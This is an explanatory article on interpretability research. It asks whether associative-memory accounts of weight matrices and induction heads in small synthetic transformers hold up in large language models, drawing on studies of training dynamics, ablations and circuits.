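# Do findings about associative memory in the weight matrices of small transformers hold for large language models?

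## What does it mean to say that a weight matrix is an associative memory?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weight matrices, large tables of numbers that training gradually adjusts, store what it has learned from its training text. An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored output vector when multiplied by the matching input vector. For example, multiplying the matrix by the vector for "France" could return the vector for "Paris".

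Since 2023, some theoretical researchers have interpreted transformer weights as associative memories. They mostly study small models, which have one or two layers and are trained on synthetic data to make them easier to analyse. Researchers can write down which pairs each matrix in such a model should store, then check whether it does. Large language models contain the same kinds of matrices, but they have far more of them, and researchers have no list of what each one is for.

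### The parts of a transformer

The model starts by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Many models add a second vector that marks the token's position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only path for information between layers. Its width, d, can range from a few hundred in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one.

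An attention head moves information between positions. Its key-query matrix determines where the head attends. If x_t is the residual stream at the current position t and x_s the residual stream at an earlier position s, the attention score is x_sᵀ W_KQ x_t. The softmax function turns the scores for all the available positions into positive weights that sum to one. The value-output matrix determines what the head writes. The head multiplies each x_s by W_VO, takes the weighted average and adds it to the stream at position t. Each of these two matrices is a product of two thinner ones, whose shared dimension is often only 64 or 128.

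A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) works on one position at a time. It computes W_out g(W_in x), where g is a non-linear function applied to each number separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The unembedding comes after the last layer and holds an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its output vector with the final residual stream, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

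Every component only adds to the stream, so the logits split into a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding, all multiplied by the unembedding. The primer also covers layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block and which most small-model analyses leave out.

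### Storing pairs as outer products

Quantities of the form vᵀWu appear throughout this architecture. In an attention score, u and v are the vectors at two positions; in a prediction, u is an input embedding and v is an output embedding. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) use this observation to ask what W must look like for vᵀWu to indicate which inputs belong with which outputs.

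The building block is the outer product vuᵀ, a matrix made from an output vector v and an input vector u. Multiplying it by some vector x gives v(uᵀx), which is v scaled by the overlap between u and x. So a single outer product stores a single pair. To store many, add them up with weights:

W = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Here αᵢⱼ is the strength of the association between input i and output j. To read it back, multiply from both sides:

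vⱼᵀ W uᵢ = Σₖₗ αₖₗ (vⱼᵀvₗ)(uₖᵀuᵢ)

Suppose the u vectors form an orthonormal set, and so do the v vectors, meaning that each vector has length one and any two different vectors in the same set have inner product zero. Then every term on the right is zero except the one with k = i and l = j, so the score is exactly αᵢⱼ.

Take two pairs, France with Paris (u₁, v₁) and Japan with Tokyo (u₂, v₂), both at strength 1, so that W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ. With orthonormal vectors, W u₁ = v₁. Paris scores 1 and Tokyo 0. Now let the two inputs overlap, u₁ᵀu₂ = 0.3, as the embeddings of two countries might well do. The same multiplication gives

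W u₁ = v₁(u₁ᵀu₁) + v₂(u₂ᵀu₁) = v₁ + 0.3 v₂

and Tokyo now gets a score of 0.3 although the input was France. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the two parts of such a sum the signal term and the noise term. How much harm the noise does depends on the rest of the matrix, as a few variants of the example show.

| Input: "France" | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Tokyo" |
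|---|---|---|
| All vectors orthonormal | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs overlap by 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Inputs and outputs both overlap by 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.6 |
| Inputs overlap by 0.3, Japan pair four times as strong | 1 | 1.2 |

In the second and third rows, the right answer still has the highest score, and scaling up the whole matrix would make the softmax give it nearly all the probability. In the last row, a strong association outweighs a weak one, so the wrong answer, Tokyo, has the highest score, and scaling up would only increase its probability.

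### Why random vectors hardly interfere

An overlap of 0.3 is large for a transformer if its vectors point in random directions. If two vectors each have d independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/d, their lengths are close to one. Their inner product is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and variance 1/d², so the sum has variance 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. That is about 0.3 when d is 11, 0.09 when d is 128 (the width in most of the experiments by Bietti and colleagues), and 0.01 when d is 10,000.

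Researchers call two vectors near-orthogonal when they are almost perpendicular. Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix produces a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the original. A model can therefore carry the same token twice in one residual stream, as two vectors that a later matrix can map to different outputs.

However, small overlaps add up as the matrix stores more pairs. For N random pairs, Zhong and colleagues put the ratio of noise to signal in the returned vector, measured by squared length, at roughly N/d. Picking the best answer from a fixed list tolerates more noise than reproducing a vector exactly. Some overlap is also useful, because strictly orthogonal one-hot inputs limit the matrix to d pairs, as *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) notes.

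All this is true of random vectors, but it is an assumption for the embeddings of a trained language model. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) calls it a technical assumption common in theoretical work on transformers. Bietti and colleagues ensured that it held in their simplified model by freezing the embeddings at random values. They also say that a fuller account of language modelling would need, among other things, more structured embeddings adapted to the data.

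### When the claim has content

Linear associative memories are much older than transformers and are not specific to them. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which applies the idea to a network that generates images, points out that any matrix can serve as one. Every matrix is a sum of outer products of vectors, so writing a weight matrix in that form tells us nothing about the trained network. Calling the matrix an associative memory becomes informative when someone specifies the vectors in advance (the embedding of this token, the output vector of that one) and the matrix turns out to pair them correctly.

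Bietti and colleagues test for this with a recall probe. They list the pairs that a given matrix should store, multiply the matrix by each input vector, and count how often the right output vector gets the highest score. The probe doesn't require any text or running the whole model, but it does require the list of pairs.

We also have reason to expect training to produce such matrices. Bietti and colleagues study one matrix between fixed input and output embeddings, trained to predict an output token from an input token. They show that the gradient of the usual loss is a sum of outer products, in which the pair of input z and output k has a coefficient proportional to the predicted probability of k minus its true probability. Each training step moves against the gradient, so it strengthens pairs whose predicted probability is too low and weakens those whose predicted probability is too high.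 After any number of steps, the matrix is its random starting values plus a weighted sum of outer products of embeddings. This result is solid for a single matrix, but *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) points out that such studies leave out the attention weights that must be trained alongside it to combine information from several tokens.

Linearity also limits what a weight matrix can store. Inside a transformer, the matrix's input is usually a sum of several vectors, representing the token, its position and the outputs of earlier layers. A linear memory responds to each part separately, W(u₁ + u₂) = Wu₁ + Wu₂, so it can ignore a part by storing nothing for it, but it cannot store a separate answer for the combination. For example, "France" with "capital" should lead to Paris, and "France" with "currency" to the euro, but the matrix can only add its response to "France" to its response to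 the other word.

The non-linear step in a feed-forward layer avoids this problem. One can read the layer as a list of entries, each with an input pattern from W_in and an output vector from W_out. Each entry contributes only to the extent that its input pattern matches the current vector. Bietti and colleagues sketch a version in which an entry contributes nothing unless the match exceeds a threshold b. With b = 0.3, the unwanted Tokyo term in the France example disappears, even in the last row of the table. However, the simplified model behind their main results has no non-linear step in its feed-forward layer, which is a single linear matrix.

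### Memory in the weights and memory of the context

Other authors use "associative memory" for something else, namely attention as a memory of the text that the model is currently reading. This usage goes back to the Hopfield network of 1982, which starts from a partial or noisy pattern and settles on a stored one. The classic version kept its patterns in a weight matrix, W = XᵀX where the rows of X are the patterns, as *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) recalls. That is a sum of outer products again. The modern version keeps the patterns themselves. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, give its update rule as

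ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

where the columns of X are now the stored patterns, ξ is the query and β sets how sharply the softmax picks a winner. Up to some learned projections this is the attention formula, with the keys of the tokens in the context as the stored patterns. A new text means a new set of patterns.

Zhong and colleagues treat both kinds of memory in one framework and distinguish them by how long their contents last. The memory that attention builds up lasts only until the model finishes its answer. What training stores in the feed-forward layers normally doesn't change. In their example, the model gets a person's name from the context if the person was just introduced in the text, and from its weights if the person is a celebrity.

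Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns their network can store grows exponentially with the dimension d. This result concerns how many patterns the softmax can tell apart when all of them are given as input, not how much a language model knows. A single attention head involves both memory in the context and memory in the weights, since the tokens it searches are context, while the key-query matrix that scores them is fixed after training and may itself store pairs. The small-model findings are about that matrix and other weight matrices.

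### Which matrix does what

The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues has two layers, one head in each, and a vocabulary of 65 characters. Most of its matrices stay frozen, and training changes only four. The function of each of these four can be written as a list of pairs. The four lists match positions with the positions before them, tokens with relabelled copies of themselves, copied tokens with their output vectors, and tokens with the tokens that usually follow.

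GPT-3, which Elhage and colleagues use for contrast, has 96 layers. Mathematically, its matrices could be associative memories too. Bietti and colleagues say that their view applies to every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding, and they argue that the thin factors inside a real head can store the same associations as one full matrix if the inner dimension is large enough. They do not claim that each matrix keeps the same role in a larger model. More heads and layers bring redundancy. Two heads that each add 0.5 to a logit have the same effect as one that adds 1, and a mechanism may form in different places in different training runs. Researchers can identify the role of every matrix in a small model but not in a large one. Without those roles, they don't know which associations to test for, so it is hard to say whether the small-model account is true of the large model or merely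 compatible with it.

To find out what a component of a large model does, researchers therefore usually intervene while the model is running. In an ablation, they remove the component or replace its output, for example with zeros or with its average over a dataset, and measure what the model then does worse. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation from one run into another to find which activations cause an output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserting one of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

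The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift in the output after patching suggests that the patched activations carry the landmark and not other information, such as the fact that the sentence is in English. Ablation cannot distinguish the two kinds of activation. But patching, too, tests only the prompts the researcher chose, and it shows where information passes without showing which pairs the weights there store. In tests on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation of the results.

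## What did the small synthetic transformers show?

Bietti and colleagues chose a task simple enough that they could work out which pairs each matrix of a two-layer transformer would need to store for the model to solve it. They then trained the model and checked whether its matrices had stored those pairs.

### The task

Bietti and colleagues generated artificial training text in sequences of 256 characters, drawn from a set of 65 distinct characters. They used the frequencies with which one character follows another in tiny Shakespeare, a small dataset of Shakespeare's writing. These frequencies are the global bigram statistics, where a bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens and "global" means the same in every sequence.

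A few characters in each sequence, the triggers, break this pattern. The same output character follows a trigger every time it appears in a sequence, but that output changes from sequence to sequence. For example, "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence, and "q" in the next. The model can predict what follows an ordinary character from statistics stored in its weights. To predict what follows a trigger, it has to look back at what followed that trigger earlier in the sequence. The output after a trigger's first occurrence is unpredictable, so the accuracy figures count only later occurrences.

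Bietti and colleagues first trained an ordinary small transformer on this data, with two layers of width 128, one attention head per layer and non-linear feed-forward layers. It predicted over 99% of the outputs correctly when the triggers were the same few frequent characters in every sequence, and 95% when each sequence had its own randomly chosen triggers. A model with one layer reached only about 55%.

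A one-layer model does poorly because the answer depends on three tokens: the current trigger, its earlier occurrence and the character after that occurrence. In "a b ... a", for example, the model should predict "b". A head scores an earlier position by comparing that position's vector with the current one, and in the first layer the vector for "b" contains nothing about the "a" before it. Two layers can solve the problem with an induction head, which finds the earlier "a" and predicts the "b" that followed it. The trained model's attention patterns fit this. Its first head always attended to the previous character, and its second attended to characters that came after earlier copies of the current one. With fixed triggers, the second head did this only for characters that had been triggers in training, which suggests that the attention weights had stored a list of them.

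### Four matrices with known jobs

Bietti and colleagues then used their simplified model, with its frozen random embeddings and linear feed-forward layer, to see what the weights store. They also froze both heads' value matrices and the first head's output matrix, and replaced the usual product of key and query weights in each head with a single matrix. That left four matrices to train.

Write e_k for the input embedding of character k, v_k for its output vector and p_t for the vector of position t. The frozen weights turn e_k into relabelled copies, R₁e_k in the first head and R₂e_k in the second. With attention scores written as x_sᵀ W x_t, where t is the current position, the following matrices solve the task:

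W_K¹ = Σₜ pₜ₋₁ pₜᵀ

W_K² = Σₖ (R₁eₖ) eₖᵀ

W_O² = Σₖ vₖ (R₂eₖ)ᵀ

W_F = Σᵢⱼ log π(j|i) vⱼ eᵢᵀ

Here π(j|i) is the global frequency with which j follows i.

| Matrix | Input | Stored output | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_K¹, first key-query matrix | A position | The position before it | 255 |
| W_K², second key-query matrix | A trigger | The relabelled copy of that trigger | Up to 65 |
| W_O², second output matrix | The relabelled copy of a character | The output vector of that character | 65 |
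| W_F, feed-forward matrix | A character | Every output vector, weighted by log frequency | 4,225 |

In the sequence "h a b e r a", "a" is a trigger and "b" is its output. At position 3, which holds the "b", the first head multiplies p₃ by W_K¹ and gets p₂, so position 2 scores 1 and the others score about 0. Among 256 positions, a score of 1 against 255 zeros gets only about 1% of the softmax weight, which is too little to focus the attention. Multiplying W_K¹ by 10 raises this to about 99%, and training can scale up a matrix in the same way.

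The first head now copies the "a" from position 2, in relabelled form, into the residual stream at position 3. That position holds e_b, p₃ and R₁e_a, so it carries both the character "b" and the information that an "a" came before it. (It also holds a relabelled position vector, which the later matrices ignore because they store nothing for it.)

At position 6, the second head multiplies e_a by W_K² and gets R₁e_a. Only position 3 contains that vector, so the head attends there. The frozen value matrix turns the "b" at that position into R₂e_b, and W_O² turns this into v_b, which raises the logit of "b".

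The feed-forward matrix W_F also responds to the "a" at position 6, adding log π(j|a) to the logit of each character j. A softmax over these numbers alone would return the frequencies with which each character follows "a" in Shakespeare. If "a" is always a trigger, W_F can omit the terms for "a". If "a" is a trigger only in some sequences, the induction head and W_F can favor different characters, and the hand-written matrices don't determine which gets the higher logit. The trained models usually followed the induction head, but they tended to follow the global predictions when the character it retrieved was also among the top global predictions.

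### Why gradient descent stores these pairs

These four matrices are a theoretical solution. Training might have found a different one, so Bietti and colleagues also asked what gradient descent would store in each matrix.

The simplest case is one matrix W between fixed embeddings, where the gradient is a sum of outer products weighted by the prediction errors. The outer product v_k e_zᵀ is the derivative of the logit v_kᵀ W e_z with respect to W. The prediction error is the derivative, with respect to that logit, of the cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token). Written out, this is their Lemma 1:

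∇L(W) = Σₖ E_z[(p̂(k|z) − p(k|z)) vₖ e_zᵀ]

Since the embeddings are fixed, this is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the predicted probabilities at the optimum roughly equal the true ones. The feed-forward matrix is close to this case early in training, because the current character is by far the most useful part of its input.

The other matrices receive sums of many vectors, most of them irrelevant. Lemma 2 therefore allows any input vector x, with correct answer y:

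∇L(W) = Σₖ p(y=k) vₖ (μ̂ₖ − μₖ)ᵀ

Here μ_k is the average input among the examples whose answer is k, and μ̂_k is the average input over all examples, each weighted by the probability that the model gives to k. Before training, that probability is the same for every example, so if all answers are equally common, μ̂_k is the overall average input. The first training step then pairs v_k with the difference between the average input for answer k and the overall average.

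Suppose the input is e_y + p_t, where the position t is random and independent of the answer. The average input for answer k is e_k plus the average position vector. The overall average is the mean character embedding plus the same average position vector, so subtracting it from the average for answer k cancels the position vectors. With 65 equally common characters and exactly orthonormal vectors, the correct answer's score after one gradient step is 64 times as large in absolute value as each wrong answer's score. Bietti and colleagues call this step highly idealised because it assumes infinite data and very wide embeddings.

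An informal theorem extends the argument to the whole induction head. In a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough to learn the head, one each on W_O², W_K² and W_K¹, in that order.

At the start of training, attention is uniform and the second head outputs an average of the whole sequence. If the answer is "b", the sequence always contains a "b", while the other characters are no more common than usual. The first training step therefore pairs the relabelled "b" with the output vector of "b". Predictions stay close to chance because the average also includes all the other characters in the sequence.

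Once W_O² has been learned, attending to a character raises that character's logit, so the loss falls if the second head attends to the position of the answer. The first head still averages over everything it can see, but the trigger makes up a slightly larger share of that average just after it has appeared than at a typical position. This difference lets the second step pair each trigger with its relabelled copy. The second head then attends to everything from the first occurrence of the trigger onwards, and the third step narrows its attention by pairing each position with the one before it.

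The proof assumes a single trigger, uniform character frequencies and no feed-forward layer, and the last step replaces the second softmax with a linear approximation. Its bounds also guarantee that the signal in W_K² exceeds the noise only if the vocabulary is large compared with the square of the sequence length. The experiments were far from meeting this condition, with 65 characters and sequences of 256. Bietti and colleagues say that one of their bounds is crude and could be refined. For now, the theorem explains why the order of learning is plausible, but the evidence that the trained model stores the pairs comes from the experiments.

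### What the recall probes found

The recall probe measures the share of a matrix's target pairs for which the correct output vector scores highest. For W_O², random guessing would be right one time in 65. The feed-forward matrix, W_F, stores frequencies rather than single answers, so Bietti and colleagues instead measured how far the predictions from W_F alone were from the true bigram frequencies.

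In a first set of experiments, the researchers removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the outputs of triggers and froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The key-query matrices learned nothing until W_O² was learned. W_O² learned the correct pairs even while the attention was still random, although the model's accuracy remained poor. W_K² was easier to learn with W_K¹ frozen than W_K¹ was with W_K² frozen, and training them together seemed to help both. These results agree with the order in the theorem, and because the researchers controlled when each matrix was trained, they are stronger evidence than watching the probe scores rise one after another.

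When all the matrices were trained together on the full task, the transformer learned the global bigrams first. The probe score for W_O² also rose early, but this had little effect on the predictions. Accuracy on the triggers took longer to improve, probably because the key-query matrices were slow to learn.

The trained matrices only approximated the targets. W_K¹ stored early positions faster and more strongly than late ones, since a head only needs to find the first occurrence of a trigger, which is usually near the start. W_K² had weaker associations for capital letters, which are less common in the data and so rarely served as triggers. The associations in W_O² were about equally strong, as expected when all outputs are equally common.

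Later in training, the probes' recall scores for W_O² and W_F fell slightly. Bietti and colleagues suggest that W_F had started to use the induction head's output, which was by then part of its input, to detect whether a character was a trigger in the current sequence. If so, their target for W_F no longer quite matched what it had to compute. So even with only four trained matrices, assigning each a separate function was an approximation, and a lower recall score could mean that a matrix had gained an additional function.

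They also trained a more realistic version with layer normalisation and a non-linear second feed-forward layer, in which every parameter was trainable, including the embeddings. The loss, the accuracy and the recall probes behaved much as before, which is the best evidence in the paper that the result doesn't depend on frozen random vectors. However, the model still had only two layers with one head in each, and it was trained on the same artificial text. Its embeddings only had to represent 65 characters and their positions.

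### The data decides which pairs a matrix stores

A model can solve its training task with a different set of associations. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a similar copying task in a single-layer model. One layer was enough because they included the previous token's embedding in every input vector, so the model didn't need a first head to supply it.

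In their training sequences, the same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, appears before the first trigger and between the first output and the second trigger. The answer is therefore always at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at position 2ℓ + 3. A key-query matrix can find the answer by pairing triggers with triggers, as an induction head does, or by pairing positions with positions. Both methods get every training sequence right, but the positional method fails when the two counts differ.

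Kawata and colleagues show that one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the key-query matrix write both kinds of pair, and that the data determines which is stronger. Varied gaps spread the positional signal over many pairs, whereas more triggers weaken the signal for each trigger. They measure the variety of the gaps by

R(D) = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ. If all sequences have the same gap, R is 1. If the gap is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 19, R is about 0.14. The model learns the induction head when R is below a threshold and the shortcut when R is above one, and both thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the number of triggers. They prove this for finite samples too, though with exactly orthogonal embeddings.

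In either case the key-query matrix is an associative memory, and the accuracy on the training data is the same. To find out which pairs the matrix stores, researchers have to probe it or test the model on sequences with unequal gaps. Bietti and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect when they drew the training outputs from the Shakespeare bigrams. That model was less accurate on outputs that didn't follow the bigram frequencies, while a model trained on uniformly drawn outputs did well on both kinds of output.

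### Frequent tokens, overlapping embeddings and loss spikes

In real text, some words are far more common than others, and related words tend to have similar embeddings. In *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024) worked out how these two properties affect the training of a single matrix between fixed embeddings, where every input has one correct output. They tracked each input's margins, which are the differences between the score of its correct output and the score of each competing output. The matrix gets an input right when all of that input's margins are positive.

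With orthogonal embeddings, the associations barely interfere with each other. With two possible outputs, the margin of input x eventually grows like log(p(x)·t), where p(x) is the frequency of x and t is the training time. An input that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to reach the same margin. But the gap between the two margins stays near log 10, or about 2.3, while both keep growing, so the relative difference shrinks. If the matrix has room for all the pairs, it ends up storing rare and frequent ones about equally strongly.

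Overlapping inputs change the early part of training. Suppose "France" makes up 75% of the examples and "Japan" 25%, their embeddings overlap by 0.95, and the only outputs are Paris and Tokyo, with orthonormal output vectors. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size η changes the margin of "Japan" by

η(p₂ − αp₁) = η(0.25 − 0.95 × 0.75) ≈ −0.46η

The step that trains the matrix on France also shifts its prediction for Japan towards Paris. With η = 10, the probability of the right answer for "Japan" falls from 50% to about 1%, and the average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.16. Cabannes and colleagues prove that a large enough step can make such a spike in the loss arbitrarily high. In this two-input case the damage is temporary, because both margins eventually become positive whatever the step size. Large steps speed up learning in the long run but cause more oscillation at the start.

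The outcome is worse when the matrix has too few dimensions for its pairs. In examples with two dimensions and three or more inputs, Cabannes and colleagues found that the matrix with the lowest cross-entropy loss could get the most frequent association wrong, even though another matrix would make fewer errors overall. A matrix can store a frequent pair early in training and lose it later, as the effects of rare pairs add up.

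They then tested these ideas on the simplified two-layer transformer, with 64 tokens and widths of 64 and 128. The margins rose as the single-matrix theory predicts. Larger steps caused loss spikes but much lower losses later, and the wider model learned faster. The margins of W_O² oscillated more when the key-query matrices were trained at the same time, an effect the single-matrix theory leaves out. The test provides little evidence about unequal frequencies because the copied tokens were all equally common.

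### The simplifications

Bietti and colleagues are open about what their model leaves out, and they tried to relax several of the simplifications.

| Simplification | What Bietti and colleagues did about it |
|---|---|
| Frozen random embeddings | Trained them in the more realistic version |
| Linear feed-forward layer | Used a non-linear one in the same version |
| No layer normalisation | Added it in the same version |
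| One key-query matrix instead of a product of two | Constructed two thinner factors that store the same pairs |
| Two layers with one head each | Tried four heads per layer, which made the roles harder to assign |
| Infinite data and very wide embeddings in the proofs | Checked the first gradient step numerically and left the rest to later work |

Cabannes and colleagues call their study of a single matrix only a first step. They list factors it doesn't cover, including noisy data, adaptive optimisers (which adjust the step size for each parameter) and layers that change at different speeds.

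Later theoretical work has kept many of these restrictions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that gradient descent learns an induction head on sequences where each token depends only on the one before it. The proof covers a reduced model, because the gradients of the full two-layer architecture were intractable even on such simple data. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) treats the first layer, which copies the previous token, as already well studied. It fixes the value and output matrices by hand and trains only the key-query matrices of the second layer.

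## Do large models grow the same induction heads as the small ones?

Pretrained language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters contain attention heads that behave like the induction head in the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues. These heads form early in training, after a similar amount of text in models of very different sizes. In larger models, though, they seem to account for less of what the model can learn from its context. Most of the evidence is about how the heads behave, and there is little about which pairs their matrices store.

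### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training on ordinary text and code. The smaller ones had one to six layers, and some of these had no feed-forward layers. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Identifying induction heads from the weights is much harder in a model with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens were random so that a model couldn't predict the continuation from common patterns in language.

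They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference in their main examples jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed this jump.

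To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key (the vector that attention compares with the current position) with the previous token's key. This removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they normally lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. Olsson and colleagues also ablated individual heads in their smaller models. In the models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

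They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, because the cost of a complete set grows faster than the model does. Their own rating of the evidence shows how it weakens with size:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
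| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues also describe heads that pass the random-token test and do something more abstract. One translates between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another recognises patterns in artificial lines of text. At "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish", which has the same form (a month and an animal), and much less to "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. Olsson and colleagues picked these examples by hand and treat them as showing only that a larger role for induction heads is plausible.

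The jump in in-context learning is also less informative about large models than it seems. After the jump, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score, although the larger model predicted better at every position. The score compares the 50th and 500th tokens, so it leaves out most of the larger model's advantage, which arose within the first ten tokens. Two models can therefore have the same score while using their context quite differently.

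### When and where previous-token heads appear

An induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how these earlier heads develop in Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved during training. The experiment used nine random seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for 36 models in all.

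Each model processed sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in its training. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h was

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i−1)

where A_h(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when it processes token i. A head that always attends one token back scores 1.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Trott took the highest-scoring head of every model at every checkpoint and fitted one curve to all their scores, using only the logarithm of the training step. The curve explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95) without using model size or seed. Much of that variation is the difference between scores before and after the rise. Only four of the checkpoints come after step 1,000, so the shape of the curve just beyond that point is uncertain.

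The curves of larger models began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Curves for two models of the same size with different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for two models of different sizes.

The location of the heads varied far more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was generally lower in later layers. So even with the same architecture and training data, a given matrix may not have the same function from one run to the next.

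Trott did not test whether these heads affect the models' predictions, and an attention pattern alone cannot establish that. A head may attend to the previous token but write something that later layers don't use, or it may serve some purpose other than induction. The result is good evidence that previous-token attention develops on a common schedule in models of up to 410 million parameters within one family, but it doesn't show that the heads belong to induction circuits.

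### Stable algorithms, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined effects on predictions by looking for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that can perform a task on its own. The researchers tested circuits by replacing activations outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt, and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

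In most of these models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, in line with the earlier results. The heads in a circuit then kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names into the answer at 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to perform the task.

The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found a circuit in which induction heads and other heads detect the repeated name. A second group of heads passes that information on, so that a third group attends to "Mary" and copies it. Once the circuit had formed, these steps remained important for the rest of training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed in some ways. For example, all but the smallest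 used heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens.

This is the best evidence here for a mechanism carrying over from a smaller model to a larger one, but it carries over only in its sequence of steps. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The induction heads also have a different role. In the two-layer model, the induction head raises the right logit directly, while in the name task, the induction heads supply information that later heads use to decide where to attend. A list of pairs based only on output vectors would leave out this second role.

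Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied simple tasks in a single model family. Harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow more varied algorithms.

### Learning a task from examples

Later ablation experiments partly fill the gap that Olsson and colleagues left for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of setting the output of every induction head to zero while pretrained models predicted artificial token sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. At these sizes, then, induction heads are necessary for at least one kind of prediction from context.

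However, "in-context learning" often means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, the model may be given several English words with their French translations and have to translate a new word. If the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, copying alone can't produce it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts whose examples had correct answers, then substituted that average for the head's output on prompts whose example answers were shuffled. If the model became more likely to give the right answer, the head carried information about the task. They tested 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

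The strongest induction heads are rarely also the strongest function-vector heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% of each had no heads in common, and in the others they shared 5–15%. But a head that scores high on one measure also tends to score fairly high on the other. This complicates ablation, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information.

To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on new tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect, so results from that model alone would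 have been misleading about larger ones.

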